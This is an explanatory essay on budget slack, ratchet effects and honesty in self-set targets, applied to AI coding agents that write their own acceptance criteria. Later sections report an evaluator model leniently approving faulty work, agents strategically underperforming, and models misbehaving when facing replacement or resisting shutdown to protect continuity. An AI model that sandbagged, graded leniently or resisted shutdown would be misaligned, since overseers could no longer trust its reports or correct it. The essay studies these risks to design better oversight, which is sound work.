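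The researchers measured honesty as the share of the available slack that students did not claim. It averaged 76.6 percent for students who got what they asked for, 64.6 percent for those whose requests the superior ignored, and 54.0 percent for those whose requests the superior cut. Krishnan and colleagues argue that people who are asked for their views take this as a promise that the views will count, and retaliate by exaggerating when the superior breaks it. Students whose requests were cut could also profit from exaggerating, while those whose requests were ignored could not.

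After five rounds, the students moved to a new superior who treated requests differently, but earlier distrust persisted. Students whose first superior had ignored or trimmed their requests scored 63.2 percent for honesty when the new one granted requests in full. Students whose requests had been granted in full from the start had scored 76.2 percent. A later version of the research, *Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Budgetary Misreporting*, found that the sense of a broken promise explained only part of the misreporting.

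Some of the trimmed students may have exaggerated to cover their costs rather than to retaliate. Suppose the real cost is $5. An honest request brings in about $4, which is too little to make the product. A request for $6 brings in about $5, so production goes ahead with no slack. By the researchers' measure, though, that request claims a third of the available slack. The difference between the trimmed and the ignored students is also only borderline significant. Still, both explanations are reasons not to trim every budget by habit, because subordinates soon learn to add the expected cut to their requests.

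If the product sold for $8, the firm would have earned an average of $2.21 a round from students whose requests it granted, $1.49 from those whose requests it ignored and $1.05 from those whose requests it cut. The hurdle that is best for selfish students should earn $1.50, almost exactly what the firm would have earned by ignoring requests, so trusting the students was more profitable than using that hurdle.

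Schatzberg and Stevens found the opposite. Their producers took nearly everything when nobody could refuse. But those producers had also played the manager and seen how heavily other people padded, and they were setting budget targets, which didn't require them to state a fact. Krishnan's students had to state a cost and never saw anyone else's request. Review probably helps most where people have already stopped being honest, and it can make things worse where they haven't.

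### Two models agree on what "done" means

In March 2026, Anthropic published the design of an experimental coding system in which one agent reviews another's plans before work starts. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator then builds the product one feature at a time. An evaluator tests each feature in a web browser, as a user would, and fails the feature if any of its scores is below a fixed threshold.

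Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluator checks whether the proposal is the right thing to build, and the two exchange files until they agree. For the file-import tool, the evaluator might object to the 95 percent threshold and the missing rule for duplicate customers, and the generator would revise its list. In a real run that produced a program for making simple video games, the two agreed on 27 criteria for one round of work.

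Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent. That agent's games were unplayable because they didn't respond to the player's input. The three-agent system produced a working game and a program with more features, but cost over 20 times as much. This single comparison can't show how much the negotiation contributed, because the planner, the agreed criteria and the evaluator all changed at once.

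The evaluator was a poor reviewer at first. It would find real faults, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tended to test superficially. The developer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in less accessible features. Anthropic nevertheless found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. These failures occurred in reviews of finished work, but an evaluator this lenient might well approve weak success criteria too.

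Without the planner, the generator had only the short request. It started building without writing a specification and produced a program with fewer features. This resembles the salesperson who proposes 85, but it doesn't show that the generator reduced the scope to make its task easier. Anthropic had instructed the planner to be ambitious, which could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who sees only the generator's proposal may miss the reduced scope, because 27 sensible criteria can describe just half of the product the user wanted.

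When a more capable model became available, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into rounds and had the evaluator review the product near the end. The evaluator still caught important omissions. In a music-production program, it found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. It could catch these omissions because it had a standard the generator hadn't written. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone.

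### A verifier that had not written the code

Sion and April tested separate review under more controlled conditions. A builder, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services and its own tests from detailed specifications. A verifier, the same model in a fresh context, then wrote a second set of tests without having seen the builder's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more. The researchers checked how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught, and repeated the whole process five times.

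The builder's tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4 percent. The verifier did better on 11 faults and the builder on one, with 34 ties. One fault tied a payment's retry code to the login session instead of to the user, so someone who logged in again and retried a payment could pay twice. The builder had programmed the retry code correctly but never tested for this mistake. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in every run, while the verifier's tests caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

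Starting from the specification also led the verifier to raise questions, which can expose missing requirements. Sion and April had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty retry code is valid. The verifier raised that question in all five runs, but the builder and a verifier that began by reading the program never did. No model raised the question of whether an administrator may read other people's documents, though the researchers had used it as an example of an open question.

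Using a model from another company didn't help. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults, the same as the builder's own tests. One pair of models can't show whether this was because of the provider or because GPT-5.5 was worse at this kind of testing. The experiment also couldn't test the main argument for using a different model, that two copies of the same model may misread a specification in the same way, because the builder's finished programs were all correct and there was no misreading for a second copy to repeat.

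The verifier's tests would also have blocked many of these correct programs. At first, 14 of the 15 failed. Most of the failures came from a bug in the researchers' testing software, which they found because a builder disputed the results. With the bug fixed, 8 programs still failed, although only 0.7 percent of the verifier's tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a program, and if each test independently has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, a set of 100 will contain at least one wrong test about half the time.

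Antle and Eppen's hurdle has the same drawback, since a strict rule rejects good projects along with padded ones. With software, the firm can recover much of the loss by letting the builder dispute a failed test and having a person decide. That person needs more information than a single verdict of "block".

Sion and April also kept the verifier's tests secret from the builder, which received only a report of what had gone wrong and with which input. Otherwise the builder could have worked towards the tests instead of the specification. In Anthropic's system, both agents had access to the agreed criteria. A firm can use both agreed criteria to direct the work and hidden tests to check it.

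### What a reviewer needs

Several coding tools require the user to review and approve a plan or a list of criteria before the agent starts. A user who knows only what is in the proposal can check little more than its wording. Similarly, a superior in a firm needs some idea of the possible costs to choose a sensible hurdle. For the import tool, the person who knows what to check may be someone in the billing department who remembers what happened the last time a customer appeared twice. If there is nothing about billing in the request or the files, the user could learn more from ten minutes with that person than from a second model's review.

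An agent can make the user's job easier by listing its unanswered questions beside its criteria. Sion and April propose such a document, which a person approves before anyone writes the program. It states what the builder must demonstrate, what evidence will count and which points remain open. They argue that people should review this document and the resulting evidence instead of the code, because the document's length depends on the number of requirements, not the size of the program.

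Even so, reading the criteria can take a long time. The video-game program had ten rounds of work. If each had 27 criteria, a user would have 270 to approve, which would take four and a half hours at a minute each. A user who skims the list in five minutes and approves it has given the same formal approval, but is unlikely to notice a missing rule.

Sion and April used no human reviewers in their experiment, and they call for a study of whether such documents improve people's decisions. Anthropic's comparison didn't measure human review of plans either. Both are therefore much more direct evidence for review by a second model than for approval by a user.

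A reviewer also shouldn't gain from saying yes. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the team meeting its targets has a reason to approve easy ones, as does a user who needs the import tool by Friday and is reviewing the agent's proposed criteria. For AI verifiers, Sion and April recommend that the verifier's reward shouldn't depend on the builder's success, and that the builder's system shouldn't be able to configure the verifier or shut it down. But a reviewer who doesn't care about the outcome may not read carefully, so it helps if the reviewer loses something when a bad list of criteria gets through.

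Review of people's proposals works partly before anyone reads them, because subordinates who expect a refusal ask for less. An AI agent may not do the same, even if a second model catches its mistakes. To test this, one could give an agent the same request with and without a warning that a reviewer may reject its criteria, then compare the first drafts. If the warning makes no difference, review can help only by correcting the criteria that someone checks. Occasional checks may be enough to restrain employees, but an agent that doesn't respond to the prospect of review would need checking every time.

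## Does repeated dealing make self-set targets more honest or less?

Repeated dealing can make self-set targets more honest or less. When a good result brings a harder target, subordinates have a reason to hide what they can do, and at one large drinks company this cost a substantial share of sales. But people also tend to pad their figures less when others will see and remember them. Many AI agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so neither pressure affects them in the usual way, though a user can still learn a lot from a model's past results.

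### Why someone who can sell 100 sells 90

Suppose a salesperson can sell 100 units a quarter and will leave the firm in two quarters. Meeting the target earns $500, and each unit above it earns another $10. The first target is 85. The manager will set the second target ten units above whatever the salesperson sells in the first quarter.

| First-quarter sales | First bonus | Second target | Second bonus | Total |
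|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $650 | 110 | $0 | $650 |
| 95 | $600 | 105 | $0 | $600 |
| 90 | $550 | 100 | $500 | $1,050 |
| 85 | $500 | 95 | $550 | $1,050 |

Selling 90 instead of 100 costs the salesperson $100 now and saves a $500 bonus later. Selling less than 90 brings no further gain, because each unit given up costs $10 this quarter and returns $10 the next. Holding back sales now to protect later pay is the ratchet effect, which economists know from central planning. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, describes a planner who revises the incentive scheme after seeing what a firm has produced.

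When people set their own targets, slack (proposing less than they can achieve) goes together with the ratchet effect (doing less work so that later targets stay low). If a salesperson proposes 85 and then sells 100, their next low proposal will be hard to believe. To keep proposing low targets, they also have to sell less than they could.

### What happens after a good year

Superiors have good reason to use past results, because they can learn from them some of what the subordinate knows. Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) tested a rule that stopped participants from proposing a budget below a limit based on their past performance. According to Stevens, this reduced slack as effectively as a truth-inducing pay scheme. But the budgeting experiments of that period lasted three rounds at most, so participants had little time to discover that a poor result would lower the limit.

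Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, distinguish ratcheting, the use of past results to set new targets, from the loss of effort that may follow. If *B* is the old target, *A* the actual result and *g* the growth the firm expects everywhere, then

new target = *B* + *g* + λ(*A* − *B*),

where λ is the share of the surplus or shortfall that carries over. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, found that λ was larger after good years than after bad ones, as Aranda and colleagues report. Suppose 80 percent of a surplus carries over but only 30 percent of a shortfall, and *g* is zero. A unit with a target of 100 that beats it by 10 gets a target of 108. If it then misses by 10, the target falls only to 105. One lucky year has made the target harder for good, or at least for a long time.

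The managers in Leone and Rock's study responded with accounting choices that offset temporary gains in earnings, but other managers change the work itself. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that retail store managers who had three good quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to beat the following year's target.

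### What the ratchet cost one company

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) estimates the sales lost to ratcheting, the practice of raising goals after good performance, at CCU, Chile's largest beverage producer and distributor. About half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. In some divisions, supervisors set the goals at their own discretion, and some raised them much more than others did after a good month. In August 2016, the company moved these divisions to a published formula that treated everybody alike. This reduced ratcheting for salespeople whose supervisors had done it heavily and increased it for those whose supervisors had done it less.

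The researchers compared how the groups' sales changed and estimated that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 percent on average. Eliminating it would have raised them by 34 to 39 percent, but they regard this as an upper limit because no firm can credibly promise never to use past results. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average level to a high one, so a firm that only reduces heavy ratcheting may gain less than it hopes.

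The salespeople seem to have limited their sales deliberately. In a union document from 2017, one of them said, "I just meet the goals." Under the new formula, which still used past results, salespeople who had reached 80 to 90 percent of the month's goal sold 8.3 percent less per day than before reaching 80 percent. The drop was 18.1 percent just after they passed the goal and 27 percent once they were more than 20 percent beyond it. Commission stopped rising at 125 percent of the goal, which could explain part of the 27 percent drop but not the slowdown before the goal.

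An earlier field experiment at CCU gives clearer evidence that people were looking ahead. Brahm and Poblete raised the goal for one product category and lowered it for another. Salespeople whose supervisors didn't ratchet sold more in the category with the easier goal, where extra effort now paid better, while those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold more in the category with the harder goal.

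CCU's supervisors and formula set these salespeople's goals, but the same reasoning applies to a self-set target whenever past results limit what a superior will accept.

Senior managers may respond differently. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives. Good performance led to higher targets, as in other studies, but managers then considered the new targets easier. This can happen when a firm takes back only part of a lasting gain. If a manager with a target of 100 learns how to reach 120 every year, a new target of 110 is higher but easier to meet. Matějka and colleagues therefore rejected the ratchet effect for these managers, and showed that earlier tests could indicate one where none existed. The finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. So a rising target doesn't prove that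 people are holding back, because whether they do depends on how much of the gain they expect to keep.

### Weakening the ratchet

The obvious remedy is to fix the rule in advance, as the Soviet scheme did by setting targets and rates for years ahead. If the manager in the two-quarter example announces at the start that the second target will be 95, the salesperson sells 100 both times and earns $1,200. But after seeing the first quarter's 100, the manager would like to raise the second target, and if the salesperson expects this, the announcement has no effect.

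A published rule can also contain a ratchet. CCU's formula was

goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

An extra 100 cases sold in March therefore adds 25 cases to the April goal, 15 to May's, 10 to June's and 50 to the next March's. These additions total 100, so each extra case sold raises later goals by one case in total. The formula makes the ratchet predictable and spreads it over a year, but doesn't remove it.

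Basing targets on other people's results more directly breaks the link between an employee's results and their next target. If a salesperson's next target is the average of what nine colleagues sold, selling 100 instead of 90 doesn't raise it. Some governments similarly reimburse each hospital at the average cost of a comparison group, so an efficient hospital keeps most of what it saves.

Aranda and colleagues found a softer version of this in 376 branches of a travel retailer. A branch's target rose more if its previous target had been below what comparable branches achieved. After a good year, the target rose less if it had already been above the other branches' results. The company apparently used the comparison to judge how much a good year revealed about the branch. The study covers how the company set targets but not whether its branches then worked harder.

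Comparing branches doesn't work if they face different conditions or agree to hold back. Bojilov and colleagues describe an experiment by Cardella and Depew (2018) in which people whose output was measured as a group held back only when they could communicate. Copies of one AI model might all hold back, or all inflate their forecasts, without communicating.

Outside options also reduce the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition and almost none with it. CCU dominates its market, so its salespeople had few similar employers to move to, and the losses there are probably larger than in most firms.

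Trust may also help where a firm can't commit itself formally. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes an accountant who could close the month's books in 10 hours but fears that this will become the permanent standard. The article reports Bol and Lill's (2015) finding that employees who trust their superiors keep working hard after reaching a target.

### When a reputation restrains padding

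A subordinate who pads today may lose something later. Suppose padding brings a one-off gain *G*, the superior has a chance *v* of finding out, and discovery costs the subordinate *L* in every later period. Let δ be the weight that the subordinate gives to the next period compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

*v* × *L* × δ/(1 − δ) is more than *G*.

The salesperson who proposed 85 while expecting to sell 100 gained $150. Suppose the chance of discovery is one half, the resulting loss of trust costs the salesperson $50 a quarter, and the quarterly discount factor δ is 0.9. The expected loss is then $225, so the salesperson does better by proposing an honest target. But if the salesperson will leave after two more quarters, the expected loss is only about $43, which is less than the gain from proposing 85.

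Reputation can therefore discourage padded targets only if the subordinate keeps the same identity over time, so that whoever padded the target bears the loss. Outcomes must also become visible, and the subordinate must care about the future.

One result can't prove that a target has slack, but a long run of results can come close. If a salesperson honestly sets quarterly targets they have an even chance of meeting, and the quarters are independent, the chance of meeting at least 18 out of 20 is about 1 in 5,000. But if the firm wanted targets that people meet nine times in ten, the same record would be ordinary. A superior therefore has to say which kind of target they want before treating such a record as evidence of slack.

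Stevens studied reputation in an experiment where it had almost no financial consequences. The 52 students set budgets for five rounds, and the manager, played by the experimenter, had to accept every budget and couldn't change anyone's pay, so a student who padded a budget risked only looking dishonest. In the last round, average slack was 60 percent of expected output when the manager saw nothing, 26 percent when the manager saw the budget, and 36 percent when the manager saw both the budget and the previous round's output. Only the difference between 60 and 26 percent was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that showing the manager past output as well reduced slack further.

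Afterwards, Stevens asked the students how much they had cared whether the manager thought their budgets appropriate. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average answer was 4.5 when the manager saw the most information, 3.9 when the manager saw only the budget and 2.8 when the manager saw nothing. Students who said they cared more also padded less, although those who padded heavily may have preferred to say they didn't care. In the group the manager couldn't observe, more students chose the maximum slack as the rounds went on. Repetition alone doesn't make people honest, and they may learn from it how much they can pad without consequences.

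Audits make reputation matter more. In *Strategic Reputation Building and Norm Enforcement*, Arnold and Schreiber (2011) studied superiors who could check a subordinate's figures after approving a budget. Superiors' willingness to audit depended on whether subordinates could build a reputation for padding budgets, or superiors a reputation for punishing it. Audits were particularly useful against padding when reputations mattered.

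Whether people keep the same partner also matters. In a capital-budgeting experiment, subordinates reported costs to superiors who could audit them and impose a fine. Superiors audited even though nobody would have if everyone had cared only about money. Their fines averaged about 90 percent of the slack. When participants met a new partner each round, reputation reduced slack and raised superiors' earnings. These benefits disappeared when the same two people stayed together. Subordinates retaliated for earlier fines by padding more in later rounds, which made audits less effective. A record that strangers can read may therefore limit slack more than a long relationship does.

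### Does an AI agent have a reputation to protect?

A coding agent that opens a new session for every task doesn't remember that its last import tool created duplicate invoices. The user remembers, but the agent can't consider that failure when drafting new criteria unless someone tells it. It also can't anticipate the next task, so it lacks an employee's usual reasons to protect its reputation or to hold back for fear of a harder target.

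Thousands of copies of one model may be working for different firms at once, and users judge them all by a shared record. If one copy writes lenient criteria to finish sooner, nearly all the damage to that record falls on the others. People in this position would be strongly tempted to free-ride. But copies of a model aren't independent of each other as people are, so if one is disposed to write lenient criteria, the others usually will be too.

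A developer may also replace a model while keeping the product's name, so that users apply the old version's reputation to a system that behaves differently. Employees change over the years too, but gradually, and they keep most of their habits.

Users see only part of the outcome. They can tell at once that a tool has failed its tests, but may not discover for months that there were too few tests. By then the session is over, and somebody has to trace an error, such as a duplicate invoice, back to a missing criterion. A reputation based on passed tests would therefore reward agents for writing easy ones.

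Persistent personal agents come closer to an employee's position. Su describes products such as Meta's Muse and OpenClaw that give an agent an account, long-term memory and a continuing stream of tasks. According to Su, however, these products don't tie the agent's resources or permissions to its performance. The user sets the permissions and buys the service tier. The agent therefore loses little from a poor record, so *L* in the formula for reputation is close to zero.

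Memory can also work against the user. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that anything in an agent's context (the text it can draw on while working) is private information if its supervisor hasn't seen it. An agent that works for the same firm for a year accumulates a lot of private information, and might become as hard to supervise as a long-serving department head.

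### A theorem about persistence

Su argues that continuity of identity is a precondition for sustained effort, and offers a theorem to support this. An agent chooses between high and low effort in each period and earns a bonus for every success that the user verifies. If the user verifies a failure, the bonus ends for good. Let *u*_H be the agent's average payoff per period from high effort, after subtracting the cost of the effort, and *u*_L its payoff from low effort. Su compares working hard in every period with slacking once and earning nothing afterwards. High effort is worthwhile if

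*u*_H/(1 − δ) ≥ *u*_L, which gives δ ≥ (*u*_L − *u*_H)/*u*_L.

Suppose the bonus is $10 and the user checks every result. High effort costs the agent $5 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while low effort costs $1 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The agent's expected payoff is $4 from high effort (*u*_H) and $5 from low effort (*u*_L), so it works hard if δ is at least 0.2. If the user wipes the agent's memory after each task, δ is zero and the agent chooses low effort.

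However, an agent needs continuity to sustain high effort only if the immediate bonus is too small. With a bonus of $14, high effort brings an average of $7.60 and low effort $7.40, so even an agent with no future would work hard. Su's claim that such an agent can't sustain high effort, however large the bonus, doesn't follow from the theorem.

The threshold is also too low. The proof assumes that low effort always ends the relationship and high effort always preserves it, but the user observes only success and failure. In the example, a hard-working agent still fails one time in ten and loses its bonus, while a lazy one avoids this six times in ten. Allowing for both raises the required δ from 0.2 to about 0.48. Valuing future dealings can still make effort worthwhile when the bonus alone doesn't, but the agent has to value them more than the theorem implies.

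Su's supporting evidence on persistence is a simulation of an agent working through 3,000 tasks, but it doesn't test the theorem. Removing continuity from the full system changed the return on resources by 0.1 percent. The simulated bonuses were large enough to motivate effort without continuity, and Su presents the result as a boundary case. Testing the theorem would have required a simulation with weaker checks and smaller bonuses, which Su did not run.

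In the simulation, effort also fades quickly without a renewed contract, falling halfway to its final level after about 41.5 tasks under a fixed prompt. But this result only repeats an assumption, because Su programmed effort to decay with a time constant of 60 tasks, which implies a half-life of 41.6. Su's separate experiment with real models used isolated tasks, so it didn't test repeated dealing.

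Even if the theorem about effort is correct, it doesn't settle whether an agent would set honest targets, because Su's agent doesn't propose any. An agent that valued its future might write demanding criteria to earn trust, or it might write easy ones to avoid a verified failure that would end the arrangement. The choice would depend on whether the user punished weak criteria as reliably as failed work.

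Su also recognises a danger in giving an agent something to lose, since an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist being switched off. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests in which models misbehaved after learning they were about to be replaced. An employee with a reputation to protect may likewise hide a failure. A developer who uses reputation to discourage easy targets could therefore also give the agent a motive to hide its failures.

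### A track record without a motive

A model's track record gives the user information even if concern for its reputation doesn't change what the model does. The record can therefore be useful even when the model has no memory and no future it values, as long as the user knows which model did the work.

An advantage of AI agents is that firms using copies of the same model can pool their reviews of its work. If one firm reviews ten of the model's criteria lists and finds a serious omission in three, the true rate could plausibly be anything from a few percent to nearly 60 percent. If several firms pool 400 reviews and find the same 30 percent rate, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. No employee could build up a comparable record in a few weeks, and because the copies share habits, the pooled rate is relevant to the model's next task.

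To judge the agent's targets, the firm needs to record more than passes and failures. For the import tool, it would record the agent's forecast of 99.9 percent, its proposed threshold of 95 percent, the result and the faults found later. Comparing forecasts with results over many tasks would distinguish slack from overconfidence, and the later faults would show what the agent's criteria tend to omit.

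The firm can then set targets relative to what comparable tools achieved. If twenty comparable import tools preserved at least 99.8 percent of rows, the firm can reject the 95 percent threshold without knowing this agent's private estimate. This works best if the comparison includes different models, because tools built by copies of one model may share a weakness. The comparison won't reveal a requirement that every earlier list of criteria omitted.

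When the model version changes, the firm should give the old version's record less weight. One simple method is to treat that record as a small number of trials of the new version. Suppose the old version wrote weak criteria in 10 percent of cases, and the firm counts its record as 20 tasks, two of them with weak criteria. If the new version then writes weak criteria for four of its first ten tasks, the combined estimate is six out of 30, or 20 percent. The firm's choice of 20 is a judgement about how similar the versions are. To inform that judgement, it can give both versions the same old requests and compare their criteria. Su similarly proposes comparing an agent's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks before and after a change.

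Su's proposed system also uses verified performance to decide what an agent may do. An agent would start with permission only to read files and earn permission to draft, send messages and run code. A firm could likewise let an agent with a good record write its own acceptance criteria for small tasks, but require approval of its criteria for larger ones. This would limit the damage even if the agent never responds to the prospect of promotion.

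The company that sells the agent does have a reputation in the ordinary sense, because it keeps its name, expects future customers and can change how the next version behaves. Publishing records of the weak criteria each version proposes would give the company a reason to improve the criteria, but also a reason to tune its models to whatever the records measure.

### Could a ratchet arise during training?

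Developers often give a model harder tasks as it improves, since it learns little from tasks it always solves. This looks like a ratchet, because success now brings harder tasks later. An employee in that position would consider holding back.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model much less reason to hold back. The algorithm usually credits each attempt with the reward from that attempt alone, so the harder tasks that follow a success don't count against it. Holding back might earn more reward over the whole training run, but the algorithm doesn't compare whole runs.

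That protection disappears if one training episode contains several linked tasks. An agent in the salesperson's position, with two quarters left and trained on the sum of both bonuses, would earn a total of $1,050 by selling 90 in the first quarter and $650 by selling 100. Training would therefore favour holding back. A long project in which the user raises the standard after each delivery has the same structure. Developers could avoid teaching agents to hold back by fixing the later standards before the episode begins, or by basing them on other agents' results.

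A model might also hold back because it understands what a good result will lead to. Rauba and colleagues cite 2025 research on agents that strategically underperform to gain access to resources. This resembles the ratchet effect because the agent accepts a worse result now for an advantage later, but it isn't evidence that harder training tasks cause agents to underperform. To isolate a ratchet, researchers could give an agent two linked tasks and vary only whether its score on the first sets the standard for the second. Lower first scores under that rule would show that the agent was holding back to keep the second standard low.

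## Why do people claim less slack than they could, and do AI systems show the same restraint?

People claim less slack than they could partly because they dislike lying and looking like liars. In experiments with very similar rules, they have left anywhere from 7 to 73 percent of the available slack unclaimed. AI models also reveal a good deal when theory predicts they will be vague. But in a large 2026 test they still shifted their figures in the direction that benefited them, and telling them that honesty mattered made almost no difference.

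### The prediction that fails

Agency theory, the economic study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf, traditionally assumes that subordinates care only about their own wealth and leisure. It therefore predicts that they will ask for the highest figure their superior could believe if nothing stops them. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) tested this with a "trust contract". The subordinate learns what a project will cost and requests a budget. Headquarters knows only the range of possible costs and funds any request within it. The subordinate keeps the difference between the budget and the real cost, which headquarters never finds out.

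Under this contract, lying always earns people more money and nobody can catch it. But people often asked for less than the maximum, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the participants cared about honesty as well as money. Later researchers adopted their measure of honesty, the share of the available slack that a person leaves unclaimed. It is 1 for someone who reports the truth and 0 for someone who claims all the slack.

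Scores like 0.4 are harder to explain than scores of 0 or 1. Douthit and Stevens define honesty as a preference that makes false statements unpleasant. If all lies were equally unpleasant, people would either tell the truth or take everything. Partial honesty makes sense if the discomfort grows faster than the lie. Suppose a person who adds *s* dollars of slack feels discomfort worth *s*²/40 dollars. The first dollar adds almost no discomfort, but the twentieth adds about a dollar's worth, so they stop at $20. If a good excuse halves the discomfort, they stop at $40.

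### When trusting people earns more

A firm can profit from this restraint. In Antle and Eppen's model, a project brings in $8 and costs anywhere from $2 to $8. A firm that assumes everyone lies should refuse any request above $5, which earns it $1.50 on average. A firm that funds every request earns whatever slack people leave unclaimed. The average project could earn $3, so with an honesty score of η, the firm's average profit is $3η, provided that people are equally honest at every cost. Funding every request is therefore more profitable than the $5 limit when η is above one half.

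The firm can also combine the two. Suppose it refuses requests above a cap but pays only what people ask for below it, and people leave the same share η of the slack under the cap. If *D* is the width of the cost range ($6 here), the best cap is *D*/(2 − η) above the lowest cost, and the average profit is

*D*/(2(2 − η)).

With η at one half, the best cap is $6 and the firm earns $2, compared with $1.50 from either pure trust or the hurdle. In theory, the combination never does worse than pure trust. But the formula assumes that people stay just as honest when the firm can refuse them, and the experiments on rejection authority give reason to doubt that.

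Hafalir and Menzies (2022), in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs*, build the dislike of lying into the theory. If the subordinate dislikes lying enough, the firm can offer the contract it would use if it knew everything. If she dislikes it less, a contract adjusted to her reluctance still does better than the classic one, which ignores it. When the firm doesn't know how reluctant she is, some lying happens even under the best contract. They also suggest that incentive contracts may start a vicious circle, because offering one signals distrust, and people who feel distrusted may mind lying less. The students in Cardinaels and Yin's experiment, who took an incentive contract as a sign that others were overstating their costs, behaved much as this predicts.

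### What weakens the restraint

If restraint comes from discomfort, an excuse for claiming slack should weaken it. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) paired 174 students as division managers and assistants. Some managers kept all the slack in their budgets, while others split it equally with the assistant, which gave them the excuse that a colleague benefited too. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that each unit of slack was worth the same to the manager in both cases.

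Honesty averaged 0.19 when the manager kept everything and 0.10 when the assistant got half. The difference is small, and a gap this size would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time on a two-sided test. Still, a follow-up suggests that managers used the assistant mainly as an excuse to be less honest. When 23 other managers could choose between keeping half of the slack and keeping 80 percent, they chose the larger share in 78 percent of cases.

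A second experiment produced a much larger effect. Assistants first stated how far they thought the manager should inflate the budget, and the researchers passed some of these answers on. Managers scored 0.62 if their assistant wanted an honest budget, 0.23 if the assistant wanted an inflated one, and 0.25 if they heard nothing. So without information, managers behaved as if their assistant wanted the money. In the first experiment, 43 of the 44 managers who shared their slack said they believed this, but in the second, 17 of the 45 assistants chose the most honest answer on the scale. Some may have chosen it because it sounds good, but even a statement that was easy to make kept managers from using their assistant's wishes as an excuse.

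The unit of measurement can matter too, even when it changes nobody's pay. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019), 81 students requested steel for a factory, some in dollars and others in pounds of steel, which headquarters bought at $1 a pound. Among students who received their share of the slack in cash, honesty averaged 0.26 for requests in pounds and 0.07 for requests in dollars. Other students received tokens, which they exchanged for dollars in another room, and their honesty averaged 0.12 in both units. The researchers argue that a dollar figure makes people think of their own gain, while tokens make the gain feel less like taking money. Agency theory doesn't predict any difference, though with about 20 people in each group, the sizes of the differences are rough estimates.

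Pay schemes can also change whether people consider slack unethical. Hobson and colleagues (2011), as reviewed in Plähn's *The Influence of Peers on Managerial Honesty in Participative Budgeting* (2024), found that people on average judged slack unethical when the pay scheme rewarded it, but not when the scheme rewarded accurate targets. A truth-inducing scheme may lead people to see padding as unprofitable rather than wrong. That does no harm while the pay formula works, but it leaves less moral restraint in situations the formula doesn't cover.

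### What colleagues do to each other

Plähn also ran experiments on peers. In the first, 126 people with management experience worked in groups of three for ten rounds under a trust contract, with costs between 4,000 and 5,500 Lira (the experiment's currency). In some groups, members never saw each other's reports. In others, they saw every member's real and reported costs, and in a third set they could also pay to punish a colleague. Each point they assigned cut the colleague's earnings by 10 percent and came with a message that the colleague should have reported more honestly.

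| What group members could do | Participants | Average honesty | Firm's average profit at that honesty (Lira) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See nothing | 42 | 0.73 | 548 |
| See each other's reports | 36 | 0.50 | 375 |
| See reports and punish | 48 | 0.61 | 458 |

The profit column applies the calculation above to these costs. The best hurdle for selfish people would earn 375 Lira, so openness eliminated the whole advantage of trusting people, and punishment restored about half of it. However, group members influence each other, so comparing the two open conditions effectively means comparing 12 groups with 16, which is weak evidence for a gap of 0.11.

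Honesty in the open groups fell over the ten rounds. This fits the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's idea that most people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. Plähn illustrates it with a game in which two people each choose whether to follow a norm. Both get 2 if both follow it and 1 if neither does. If only one follows it, the follower gets 0 and the violator gets 4, but each also loses 4 from discomfort. Let *p* be the probability that the other person follows the norm. Following it yields 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, and breaking it yields 1 − *p*, so following is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or 71 percent. If a lone violator also expects disapproval worth 2, the threshold drops to 5/9, or 56 percent. Each lie that people see lowers their estimate of *p*, so when punishment is possible, they can see more lies before they stop following the norm.

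Openness doesn't always make dishonesty worse. In an earlier experiment by Maas and Van Rinsum (2013), people expected less dishonesty from others when performance reports were public. The effect of openness probably depends on whether people see more lying than they had assumed.

### Wanting to be honest, or to look it

A dislike of lying could explain all of these results, but so could a dislike of merely seeming to be a liar. Douthit and Stevens acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish the two. The difference should matter to a firm, because the second motive restrains people only when someone can form an impression of them.

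Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The effect of information systems on honesty in managerial reporting*, theorized that people care about appearing honest. People reported more honestly when the owner had an information system that provided some evidence of the real cost than when the owner had none, but less honestly under a precise system than under a coarse one.

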